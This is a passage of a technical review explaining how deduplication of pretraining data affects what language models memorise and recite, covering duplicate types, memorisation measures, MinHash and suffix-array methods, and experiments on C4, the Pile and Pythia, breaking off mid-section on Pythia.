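# Data deduplication and diversification in language model pretraining: what models memorise and how much data to keep

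## What duplicates, diversity, memorisation and capacity mean

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, one step at a time, what comes next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, most of it from the public web, where the same news report, legal notice or product page appears in many places. Before training, most developers therefore run some form of deduplication, which removes repeated text or reduces the number of copies. Some then apply diversification, which means choosing a subset of the remaining text that covers the subject matter more evenly. Both steps affect how much of its training text the finished model can recite and how many facts it can supply, but neither comes with a rule for how much text to keep.

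### Pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which its only task is to predict the next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the right answer slightly more probable. One full pass over the data is an epoch.

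Language models are much smaller than the datasets they are trained on. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training data for Meta's Llama models grew from about 1 trillion tokens in the first generation to as many as 40 trillion in the fourth.

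Loss measures how badly the predictions went. For a text of n tokens it is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

which is the model's average surprise at the token that actually came. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and is easier to picture. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8: it is as unsure as someone guessing among eight equally likely words. Lower is better for both. A low loss on a training text proves little, though, since the model may have stored that text in particular, and so researchers judge a model on held-out text that they kept back from training.

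### Kinds of duplicate

An exact duplicate matches another text character for character, as when two school websites both carry the line "The library closes at noon on Fridays." Near-duplicates share most of their wording, as in "Weekend hotels in Leeds from £40 a night" and "Weekend hotels in Turin from £55 a night". Semantic duplicates give the same content in different words or another language. For example, "The bridge reopened on Monday after repairs" and "With the repairs finished, traffic crossed the bridge again at the start of the week" are semantic duplicates, and a French translation of either would be one too.

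Developers routinely remove exact and near duplicates. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical sequence, in which software first compares fingerprints of whole documents to find exact copies, then compares overlapping runs of tokens to find near ones. Semantic duplicates may share hardly any wording, so finding them requires embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together.

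*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea mainly on images. It counts two items as semantic duplicates when the similarity of their embeddings reaches 1 − ε, where ε is a threshold the user sets. A very small ε matches only nearly identical items. A larger one also matches what the paper calls semantically redundant data, such as photographs of two different golden retrievers in two different parks. Neither photograph derives from the other, but the second adds little. As ε grows, deduplication gradually becomes diversification, because removing such photographs means deciding how many examples of a subject are enough.

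The kinds of duplicate also overlap. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of template pages, such as tax-rate pages for different jurisdictions. A comparison of word sequences had missed them because the inserted values changed too many of the sequences. These pages are near-duplicates by the definition above, but Li and colleagues classify them as semantically redundant because they needed embeddings to find them.

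Whether two texts count as duplicates may also depend on the model. Kazdan and colleagues took 1,000 educational web texts and made altered versions of each, including translations into Chinese, French and German. For every version, they computed the gradient, the direction in which training on that text would push a model's parameters. In weaker models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts. In more capable models, they were aligned. A translation may therefore be close to new material for a weak model but close to a repeat for a strong one. It is less certain that translations also do the harm of repeats, because Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to test this directly and used exact repeats as a worst-case substitute.

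### Where the copies come from

Most repetition on the web has a commercial or legal cause. News agencies sell one story to many papers. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes two reports that were identical except that one opened with the town and the other with the initials of the Associated Press. It also describes two nearly identical airline advertisements, one for flights from Halifax to Basel and the other for flights from Kahului to Dubrovnik. Software licences and automatic replies recur because somebody needs the wording to stay fixed. Famous texts recur because people quote them, and *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) mentions Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech as an example.

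Collecting web text also creates duplicates. Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that crawls the web repeatedly and publishes each crawl as a snapshot. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) points out that a page can appear more than once in a single snapshot. A page can also reappear in later snapshots with a new date or a corrected line, making the copies near-duplicates instead of exact ones.

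A text's copy count, the number of times it occurs in the corpus, is therefore a poor guide to its worth. A text can have many copies because people value it, as with King's speech, or because a script generated them, as with the flight advertisement.

### Measures of memorisation

Researchers have no generally accepted definition of memorisation, according to Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen's survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024, since extended to cover work from 2025). The usual test is extraction. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a string as extractable with k tokens of context if a model that picks the most probable token at each step outputs the string when prompted with the k tokens that precede it in the training data. For example, if the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four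 words with the digits, the number is extractable.

A failed extraction doesn't show that a model hasn't memorised a text, because another prompt might have worked. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued pi correctly for 25 digits when prompted with "3.14159", but for 799 digits when the prompt was "pi is 3.14159". Exact matching also misses leaks that are worded differently from the training data. Satvaty and colleagues imagine a model that has trained on a sentence stating John Smith's phone number and later writes a story in which the narrator dials that number to call him. The story would reveal the number without repeating the original sentence.

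Extraction can also overstate memorisation by counting text that any competent model could produce. Morris and colleagues give the example of "What is 2<sup>100</sup>?", whose 31-digit answer a model might have stored or worked out. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by having OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, continue Wikipedia passages by ten tokens. The model reproduced the true continuation about 24% as often for passages it had never seen as for passages from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were due to predictability alone.

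Cooper and colleagues therefore accept a claim of memorisation only when the model gives a passage a higher probability than it gives comparable passages from outside the training data. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token passages from books, that threshold was as low as 10<sup>−27</sup>. A passage just above it counts as memorised, but nobody could sample from the model long enough to see it produced. Extraction therefore measures how much text a model can recite, which is different from how much it has stored.

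Counterfactual memorisation is another way to account for text that a model could predict without training on it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as the model's accuracy on a text when the text is in the training set, minus its accuracy when the text is absent. Accuracy here is the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is right. If a model gets 90% of a page's tokens right after training on it and 40% otherwise, the page scores 0.5. To estimate these scores, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, and compared the models trained on a given text with the rest. Training that many copies of a large model would be impractical.

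The measure also scores much-copied text near zero, even when the model has memorised it, because removing one copy from the training set leaves its near-duplicates in place and accuracy hardly drops. An unusual press notice in capital letters scored 0.65, and a stock-options template scored 0.04. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39).

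Morris and colleagues measure memorisation in bits. A model that predicts a text well can compress it, and the length of the compressed text is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the text. They compare the model under study with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language, usually a larger model with much more training data. Unintended memorisation is the number of bits the studied model saves compared with the reference. If the reference needs 200 bits for a paragraph and the studied model needs 120, then 80 bits count as memorised; if the studied model needs 230, none do. The result depends on the choice of reference, so a famous speech that the reference has stored word for word would count as general knowledge. A total in bits also doesn't show whether the model would reproduce a given sentence when prompted.

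Fact recall tests whether a model produces the right content, in any wording. In Neel and Chang's example, the model is asked for the capital of Rhode Island and should answer Providence. Such questions do not detect when a model recites text that answers no question, such as a poem, and they cannot show whether a correct answer came from one page, a thousand pages or a good guess.

These differences can reverse a finding. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial grammar and followed three of them, one frequent, one less so and one rare. When they counted a string as memorised once its loss fell below a fixed level, the model began memorising the frequent string at epoch 6 and the others at epochs 10 and 12. By a counterfactual measure, the order reversed and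 the rare string came first. Whether copies increased memorisation therefore depended on the measure, even within one experiment.

### Capacity

Counting in bits makes it possible to ask for a total. Morris and colleagues define capacity as the largest amount of information about its training data that a model can end up holding, whatever the data:

$$\text{Capacity}(L) = \max_X \, \text{mem}(X, L(X)),$$

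where L is the training procedure, X a source of data and L(X) the model that results. One can picture training the same model afresh on larger and larger collections of random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. Up to some size the model stores everything. Past it the stored total stops rising, and that plateau is the capacity, which researchers often state in bits per parameter.

A second exact copy of a page adds almost no information to a collection, since the original and a count of two would be enough to reconstruct both. But training on the copy takes as long as training on a new page of the same length.

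### Two aims and an open quantity

Developers want less of one sort of memorisation and more of another. They want less verbatim copying because a model may give out somebody's phone number or reproduce a protected work at length. Neel and Chang's example of lengthy reproduction is the first act of *Hamlet*, which is out of copyright, but a model could copy a protected novel in the same way. Copying also makes test results less reliable, because if the training data included an exam question and its answer, a good mark may show only that the model has stored the answer.

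People also use these models to look things up, and a model that has kept no facts is of little use for that. Lee and colleagues, who argue strongly for deduplication, concede that answering questions without reference material requires memorisation, and that they did not investigate the possible drawbacks of deduplication. Neel and Chang also cite Vitaly Feldman's theoretical work, which showed that when data contain many rare cases, a learner must memorise some of them to predict well.

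Repeating a sentence fifty times plausibly makes it easier for a model to recite, and probably makes the fact in it easier to recall. This makes it harder to teach a model facts without also teaching it to recite text, but the two aims don't always conflict. A model could in principle learn a date of birth from ten differently worded pages and never reproduce any of them.

Now suppose a collection has 100 documents, 30 of them exact copies of documents among the other 70. A developer could keep all 100, keep only the 70 distinct ones, or choose 25 of those 70 that together cover the range of subjects. The share kept is the retention ratio, here 100%, 70% or 25%. Concern about copying is a reason not to keep all 100, but it does not settle the choice between 70 and 25. The 45 extra documents in the larger set may be largely redundant, or each may contain a fact that appears nowhere else. The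 training budget also matters, because a developer who has paid for enough computing to process 100 documents but keeps only 25 must either leave most of it unused or train on every document four times (four epochs), which reintroduces repetition.

Real retention ratios vary as widely as the invented ones. Li and colleagues cut 184.9 billion web documents to 41.4 billion by removing exact copies alone, a ratio of 22.4%. The same step kept about 83% of the documents for the open model *K2-V2* (2025). The two projects started from different material, so the gap does not mean they disagree on principle. *Institutional Books* (2026), a large corpus of digitised books, marks near-duplicate paragraphs but generally leaves them in place, so each user can decide whether to remove them.

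## Counting duplicates in corpora and copied text in finished models

Researchers can count the duplicates in a corpus without training a model. If they have a model trained on that corpus, they can check whether it reproduces text with many copies more often than text with few. Such studies cover real web text and full-sized models, but the researchers did not choose how often each text was duplicated. Text copied thousands of times may differ from other text in ways that also make it easier for a model to reproduce.

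### Duplicates in corpora

Lee and colleagues searched four English corpora for duplicates, which they defined in two ways. C4 is web text, RealNews is web text from news sites only, Wiki-40B is cleaned Wikipedia text, and LM1B is a collection of single sentences of news commentary.

To find near-duplicate documents, they listed every run of five tokens in each document and compared documents by the Jaccard index, which is the number of runs that two documents share divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair would take far too long, so they used a hashing method called MinHash to pick out likely matches. With their settings, a pair with a Jaccard index of s becomes a candidate with probability

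$$1-(1-s^{20})^{450},$$

which is 99.5% when s is 0.8 but only 1.6% when s is 0.6. They then counted a candidate pair as duplicates if changing fewer than a fifth of the tokens would turn one document into the other.

They also looked for passages of at least 50 tokens that occur word for word in more than one place, even in documents that otherwise differ. To find them, they built a suffix array, which sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so repeated passages end up next to each other.

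| Corpus | Documents with a near-duplicate | Tokens inside a repeated 50-token passage |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The corpora rank differently under the two definitions. LM1B has more near-duplicates than C4 but hardly any repeated passages, because 90% of its documents are shorter than 50 tokens, the minimum length for a match. Wikipedia has few near-duplicate articles, but its articles do share passages.

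Most clusters of near-duplicates in C4, about 1.8 million, contained only two documents, but 280 clusters had more than 5,000 each, and the largest had 250,933. One 61-word sentence about wedding ideas appeared word for word 61,036 times. These duplicates remained even though the builders of C4 had already removed repeated paragraphs. The builders of RealNews had also removed some duplicates, in their case articles that opened with the same 100 characters.

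Counting smaller units of text reveals more repetition. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed near-duplicate documents from a corpus at the Chinese company Tencent, then split the remaining text into lines and counted how often each line occurred across the corpus. They replaced dates, prices and other numbers with placeholders, so two notices that differed only in price counted as the same line. Lines that occurred once made up 54.2% of the text by length, those that occurred two to four times made up 21.8%, and those that occurred more than twenty times made up 11.1%. When they counted sentences instead, the shares were 42.9%, 23.9% and 16.7%.

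Almost half of the text therefore consisted of lines with a match elsewhere, even after document-level deduplication. Keeping one copy of each line would remove a smaller share. Wang and colleagues also read samples from each frequency range. The most frequent lines were mainly menus, copyright notices, advertisements and automatic messages, while lines with only a few copies included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposted passages.

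### Copy count, model size and prompt length

For *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, researchers at Google and two universities tested the four open GPT-Neo models (125 million to 6 billion parameters) on the Pile, the 825-gigabyte corpus used to train them. Because a random sample would have contained almost no text with hundreds of copies, they drew 1,000 passages for each combination of length (50 to 500 tokens) and narrow range of copy counts, about 500,000 in all. They prompted each model with all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as extractable if the model produced those 50 tokens exactly.

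Extraction rose roughly log-linearly with copy count, model size and prompt length. For each factor, every doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The models rarely completed passages with only a few copies, but the 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6% of those with 100 copies from a 150-token prompt. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. The largest model completed 33% of passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt.

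These rates come from a sample chosen to include text that had been copied many times. When the researchers instead drew passages at random from the Pile and gave the largest model about 950 tokens of context, it completed 7% of them.

Some completions needed no memorisation. GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile, completed about 6% of the main sample, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size that was trained on the Pile completed 40%, so most of its completions depended on training on the text.

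The same researchers found much weaker effects in Meta's OPT models. Even the 66-billion-parameter version reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. OPT's training data had been deduplicated, but it also differed from the Pile in content, and the researchers could not tell which difference explained the result.

### Generation without a prompt

Prompting a model with a long passage from its training data is a severe test, since few users will do this. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) instead let models generate text freely and searched the output for training text. The models had 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on C4 or on OpenWebText, a smaller web corpus. The researchers counted the exact copies of each 100-character sequence in the corpus, then estimated how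 often the sequence would appear in generated text of the same length as the corpus.

A model that stored its corpus and sampled from it at random would produce a sequence with ten copies ten times as often as a sequence with one. In the real models the ratio was about 1,000, so the rate rose roughly as the cube of the copy count over this range. In absolute terms, the models still produced sequences less often than the corpus contained them, and they hardly ever produced those with a single copy. Kandpal and colleagues found the same shape of curve when they changed the sequence length, model size or sampling method.

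They also tested whether an attacker could tell copied output from original output, since only about one in 1,000 of the generated 100-character spans came from the training data. They scored outputs in three ways, and the best method compared the model's perplexity with that of another model. The scores ranked a copied text above an original one up to 90% of the time when the copied sequence appeared many times in the training data, but did little better than the 50% expected from guessing when it appeared only once.

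Despite that average, the best score detected 10% of the copied sequences that appeared only once in the corpus, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of original outputs. That is a hundred times the rate expected from random guessing. At the same threshold, it detected up to 60% of the sequences that appeared many times. Consistent with this pattern, a model trained on deduplicated C4 produced about 20 times fewer distinct training sequences than one trained on the ordinary version.

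### Measurements on newer models

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, repeated the prompted test on three open models: Comma (7 billion parameters), DFM Decoder (Comma trained further on mostly Danish text) and OLMo 3 (32 billion parameters). They took 1,000 documents from each corpus, prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each document, and sampled ten continuations per prompt. The table gives the share of continuations that reproduced the document's next 50 tokens, grouped by how often the whole 100-token opening occurs in the corpus. The number of documents is in brackets.

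| Model | One copy | 2–9 copies | 10 or more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma (English text) | 0.9% (938) | 1.1% (36) | 48.5% (26) |
| DFM Decoder (Danish text) | 0.6% (941) | 4.4% (57) | 100% (2) |
| OLMo 3 | 0.2% (86) | 0.9% (703) | 2.8% (211) |

The rate rises with copy count in every row, although the highest figures rest on very few documents. OLMo 3 is more than four times as large as Comma but reproduced far less of its much-copied text, so a rate measured on one model and corpus does not carry over to another. The corpora also differ. Only 86 of the 1,000 documents from OLMo 3's corpus had an opening that occurred once, compared with 938 of Comma's (bracketed numbers).

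Without any prompt, 41.4% of OLMo 3's outputs and 17.7% of Comma's contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data. Most of the copied text was licences, code and templates. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, fewer than 1% of either model's outputs contained such a passage. Matches that long are seldom chance. Barmina and colleagues cite a control by Cooper and colleagues in which OLMo 2 32B reproduced 0.74% of 50-token continuations from its training data and 0.02% of those from other text.

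### Passages seen once

Some copied passages appear to have only one source. In 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs, the longest copied passage began with 50 tokens that occur once in the corpus. More passages count as unique when their full length is looked up, because a passage can open with stock wording and continue with something specific. Among Comma's long copied passages, 18% occurred once when judged by their first 50 tokens, compared with 50% when judged by their full length.

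In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied passages that appeared once in the training data of two open models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B. They gave a model 32 tokens of a training passage and counted the edits needed to turn its continuation into the true next 64 tokens. To exclude trivial text, they kept only passages that compression software could not shrink below 80% of their original size. The models never memorised most of these passages. For those they did memorise, the number of edits rose and fell during later training with no overall upward trend, so the models were not steadily forgetting them.

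A model could later recite some passages that it had earlier failed to recite, although it had not been trained on them again in between. Duan and colleagues recovered such passages before the model could recite them unaided by adding small random changes to its parameters and keeping the best of 200 attempts. The same procedure did not recover passages the model had never been trained on, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

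It is less certain that the model had seen these passages only once. Duan and colleagues counted a repeat when another training example from the period under study shared a run of at least 30 tokens with the passage. Two of their published examples, a blog's disclaimer about product claims and an automatic reply from an Ubuntu chat channel, look like text that exists in many versions. The study's preprint, *Uncovering Latent Memories* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2024), also listed a Creative Commons notice that appears in a great many journal articles. The published version reports a further analysis that filters repeats more strictly, but these examples make it doubtful that every passage was as rare as its count suggested.

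Rare passages make up a larger share of the text that bigger models memorise. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) sorted the text memorised by the Pythia models into sequences with at least six duplicates, sequences that follow a simple repeating or counting pattern, and sequences that are neither. This last group grew from 4.49% of memorised text in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter model. Sequences with at least six duplicates were the majority at every model size. Many of the supposedly rare sequences were legal or religious texts, and Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the models had learned the small differences between versions of a common text.

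Two groups tested how much the copies that exact matching misses matter by removing memorised text and training again. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, deleted every exact occurrence of the 50-token sequences that a model had completed. The retrained model still completed about 40% of them. When they also deleted text that only partly overlapped with the sequences, the share fell to about 1%. Near-duplicates and shorter shared fragments accounted for most of the remaining completions, and a few sequences were simple enough to predict. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact deletion with a version of OLMo 2 1B and found that the model still completed over 60% of the sequences. A model can therefore have had a great deal of exposure to a sequence even when an exact count finds only one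 copy, or none.

### Copy count and ease of prediction

Much-copied text is often simple or formulaic, so a model might recite it readily because of either the copying or the simplicity. The clearest case is in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, which also tested T5, a family of Google models that learn by filling in missing words. T5 memorised at least 6.2% of sequences with 138 to 158 copies but less than 5.1% of those with 159 to 196. The researchers found that most sequences in the group with fewer copies consisted mainly of spaces and other blank characters, so their simplicity outweighed the other group's extra copies.

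Duan and colleagues found that a model needed fewer repeats to memorise text that compresses well. Predictability can also account for much apparent copying of code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 32B completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost word for word, but a reference model completed 1.2%. The reference model may have been trained on nearly identical code, or the functions may have been standard enough to guess.

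A control model such as GPT-2 can be used to remove text that a model can predict without having trained on it, but this leaves in text that is easy to learn. For example, a model might memorise a licence in plain legal English after five exposures but need fifty for a table of part numbers. If the licence also has more copies, a chart of extraction against copy count will overstate the effect of duplication, because some of the difference is due to the wording.

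In Kandpal and colleagues' results, doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled the rate at which a model generated training sequences, whatever their copy count. If extra copies worked like extra epochs, a sequence with ten copies would be generated about 40 times as often as a sequence with one, far less than the 1,000-fold difference they measured between different sequences. Much-copied sequences may have wording that is easier to generate, which could explain part of the gap. However, an extra epoch also repeats the rest of the corpus, so it does not give one text the same advantage over others as an extra copy would. The comparison therefore cannot show how large the effect of wording is.

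Copies may also matter more for some texts than for others. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) estimates how training on other data affects a Pythia model's memorisation of sequences. For memorised sequences with more than five copies, other data tended to undo the memorisation, so further copies were needed to restore it. For rarer memorised sequences, other data had little effect. The comparison used simulated training steps and only 32 sequences of each kind. Eichin and colleagues also could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences that an earlier study had listed as memorised, probably because of small numerical differences between computers, which suggests that exact matching is a fragile test.

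Copy counts thus predict well which passages a model will reproduce, but they predict less reliably how much deleting the copies would reduce that reproduction. All these tests looked for matching wording, so they also don't show how deletion would affect the model's knowledge of facts. To measure the effect of copies alone, researchers have to vary the number of copies while keeping the text the same, either by retraining a model on a deduplicated corpus or by inserting chosen texts into the training corpus.

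## Training the same model with and without duplicates

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Lee and colleagues retrained a model on a deduplicated version of the web corpus C4. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) says deduplication is standard practice because it reduces verbatim memorisation and improves models. The evidence that it reduces memorisation is stronger than the evidence that it improves models, but the reduction was tenfold in one study and slight in another.

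### Removing repeated passages

To find passages that occur more than once, Lee and colleagues joined all the documents of a corpus into one long sequence and built its suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end. The word "banana" has six suffixes, and sorting them alphabetically gives this list:

| Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 6 | a |
| 4 | ana |
| 2 | anana |
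| 1 | banana |
| 5 | na |
| 3 | nana |

The suffix array is the left-hand column, (6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3). The computer does not need to store the suffixes, because it can look each one up in the original text.

"Ana" and "anana" are next to each other in the sorted list and share their first three letters, so "ana" occurs at both position 4 and position 2. A program can therefore find every repeat in one pass down the list by comparing each suffix with the next and noting where the two match for at least a set length. Building the array for the 350 gigabytes of C4 took under 12 hours on one large machine, and removing the repeats took less than another hour.

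Lee and colleagues set the minimum length of a duplicate passage at 50 tokens. Matches shorter than about 10 tokens were very common, as one would expect of stock phrases. They read matches of 25 tokens, found no accidental ones, and doubled that length to be safe. When two documents shared a passage of 50 tokens or more, the program cut it from one of them and kept the rest of that document.

This method misses a copy that differs somewhere in every run of 50 tokens. For example, it would miss a hotel advertisement that names the town in each sentence and is reused with another town's name.

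### Removing near-duplicate documents

MinHash can catch advertisements of that sort, because it compares whole documents and tolerates small differences. It works as follows:

1. List every run of five consecutive words in a document.
2. Convert each run to a number with a hash function, which gives the same number for the same text but otherwise behaves as if it were random. Keep only the smallest number.
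3. Repeat this with other hash functions until the document has 9,000 smallest numbers.
4. Divide the 9,000 numbers into 450 groups of 20. Two documents become a candidate pair if they agree on all 20 numbers in at least one group.

The smallest numbers are useful because they indicate the Jaccard index, s, which is the share of all the runs in two documents that occur in both. Each run in the pooled documents is equally likely to receive the smallest number, and the documents agree on that number only if the run occurs in both. They therefore agree on any one hash function with probability s, and on a whole group of 20 with probability s<sup>20</sup>. They agree on none of the 450 groups with probability (1 − s<sup>20</sup>)<sup>450</sup>, so they become a candidate pair with probability 1 − (1 − s<sup>20</sup>)<sup>450</sup>, the formula given earlier.

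| Jaccard index s | s<sup>20</sup> | Chance of becoming a candidate pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00004 | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.0008 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.0115 | 99.5% |

The chance rises from almost zero to near certainty as s increases from 0.6 to 0.8. The number of groups affects where this rise occurs. Lee and colleagues also tried 40 groups, for a stricter cutoff of 0.9. A pair at 0.8 then has only a 37% chance.

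They then computed the true Jaccard index for each candidate pair and counted the pair as a match only if the index exceeded 0.8 and the pair also met the limit on changed tokens. They linked all the matching pairs and treated each connected set of documents as one cluster, so two documents can belong to the same cluster because both resemble a third.

Requiring a Jaccard index of 0.8 can miss short pages that differ by only a few words. A page of 100 words has 96 runs of five words. Changing one word in the middle alters five runs, so the two versions share 91 of 101 distinct runs, an index of 0.90. Changing three words, well apart, leaves 81 shared runs out of 111, an index of 0.73. The two pages then no longer count as duplicates, although 97% of their words match. Short templates with several blanks can therefore remain in the data after deduplication.

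Researchers still use similar settings. For example, *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) identifies near-duplicates using five-token sequences and a threshold of 0.8.

### Copying by models trained on C4

Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about two epochs on each of three versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated passages. They then had each model generate 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens without a prompt. They counted a token as memorised if it belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word in the training data.

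| Training corpus | Size in tokens | Memorised tokens after one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 177.3 billion | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 173.7 billion | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 165.4 billion | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Removing near-duplicate documents cut only 2% of the tokens but reduced copying tenfold after one epoch. Removing repeated passages reduced it fourteenfold. After the second epoch the reductions were smaller, about sixfold and ninefold. With only one model of this size per corpus, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance, but the difference between either method and the original corpus is probably too large for that.

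The copied text was mostly advertising. GPT-Neo 1.3B, which was trained on the Pile instead of C4, also copied from its training data. More than 5% of the tokens in a large sample of its output belonged to 50-token passages from the Pile.

Lee and colleagues also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of documents. When a document had duplicates in the training set, the output of the model trained on the original C4 closely matched the true continuation more than 40% of the time. The next table gives the share of generated tokens that were memorised after one epoch, according to the 50-token test.

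| Source of the prompt | Original C4 | Near-duplicate documents removed | Repeated passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training document with duplicates | 35.88% | 3.34% | 5.71% |
| Training document without duplicates | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.22% |
| Held-out document with duplicates in the training set | 16.27% | 1.61% | 0.34% |
| Held-out document without duplicates | 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.03% |

In the row for training documents with duplicates, the copying rate fell from 35.88% to 3.34%. All three models continued the same kinds of document, so simple wording cannot explain the fall, and about nine-tenths of the copying depended on the duplicates.

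Even so, 3.34% is eight times the rate for documents that never had duplicates. Lee and colleagues suggest that removing the remainder may require stricter deduplication. Simple wording could also explain some of the remainder, since a template is still easy to continue when only one copy is left.

For documents without duplicates, removing near-duplicates from the corpus did not change the rate (0.42% in both cases). Deduplication therefore does little to protect a phone number that appears on only one page. Removing repeated passages, however, halved the rate, perhaps because documents without near-duplicates can still share passages, such as copyright notices, with other documents.

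### Effect on prediction

A model that copies less might also predict less well, so Lee and colleagues measured perplexity on held-out text. These measurements can be misleading because 4.6% of C4's held-out documents had a near-duplicate in the training set, and a model can predict those well from memorised text. Transformer-XL, an earlier model trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 10.1 on held-out sentences with a near-duplicate in its training data and 23.6 on sentences without one.

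All the models had similar perplexity on the C4 documents without duplicates. The models trained on deduplicated text did significantly worse on the documents with duplicates in the training set, as one would expect if they had stored less of that text. A developer who judged models by an uncleaned test set would therefore have some reason to prefer the model that copies more.

Deduplication sometimes improved predictions on text from outside C4. Removing repeated passages lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's perplexity on Wikipedia by almost 3 points, whereas repeated runs of a much smaller model differed by about 1 point. Training on deduplicated text also used fewer tokens in total. Finding the near-duplicates in C4 took about 41.5 kilowatt-hours, less than 1% of the energy used to train one of the large models.

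### Text that models still memorise

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, a team that included four of the same researchers tested the three C4 models again, grouping the test sequences by how often each occurred in the original corpus. For sequences with fewer than 35 copies, the model trained without repeated passages reproduced 1.2% on average, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on the original corpus. Deduplication helped for sequences with up to about 100 copies but made no difference above that. The models reproduced sequences with at least 408 copies more often than those in any group with fewer copies.

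This is surprising, because the removal of repeated passages should have left no 50-token passage with hundreds of copies. The researchers argue that no method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes can catch every duplicate, and that different reasonable definitions of a duplicate catch different ones. Hundreds of slightly altered copies, or of fragments just short of 50 tokens, could have survived. But the most-copied sequences in C4 may also be easy to predict, like the blank characters in the T5 test. Testing a model trained on other text, as the team did with GPT-2 for the Pile, would help show how much of the remaining copying occurs because the sequences are easy to predict.

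Zhang and colleagues tested whether deduplication affects counterfactual memorisation, which is how much better a model predicts a text when that text is in its training set. They compared C4 with the version from which Lee and colleagues had removed near-duplicate documents, and found no significant difference in the distribution of memorisation scores. The highest-scoring texts were mostly unaffected.

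Their measure makes this result likely, since texts with many copies score near zero anyway. The texts that score high have unusual content and few or no copies, and deduplication leaves them in the corpus. The result agrees with the unchanged 0.42% for documents without duplicates, although the two experiments used different measures and very different models. Zhang and colleagues trained small models for 60 epochs, so even a text with a single copy appeared many times during training.

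They also point out that the deduplication was conservative, since they easily found groups of near-duplicates among the low-scoring texts in the cleaned corpus. One group was a set of placeholder pages from a website for former school pupils, identical except for the names of the person and the school. When measured, these pages were close to the threshold that Lee and colleagues had chosen.

### The Pythia comparison

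*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) made a much larger comparison and found a much smaller effect. For each of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, it released one model trained on the Pile and one trained on a deduplicated Pile. Deduplicating with MinHash at a threshold of 0.87 reduced the corpus from 334 billion tokens to 207 billion.

Every model trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is slightly less than one epoch of the original Pile but about one and a half epochs of the deduplicated version. In the deduplicated runs, a second pass over about half of the corpus therefore replaced much of the original repetition.

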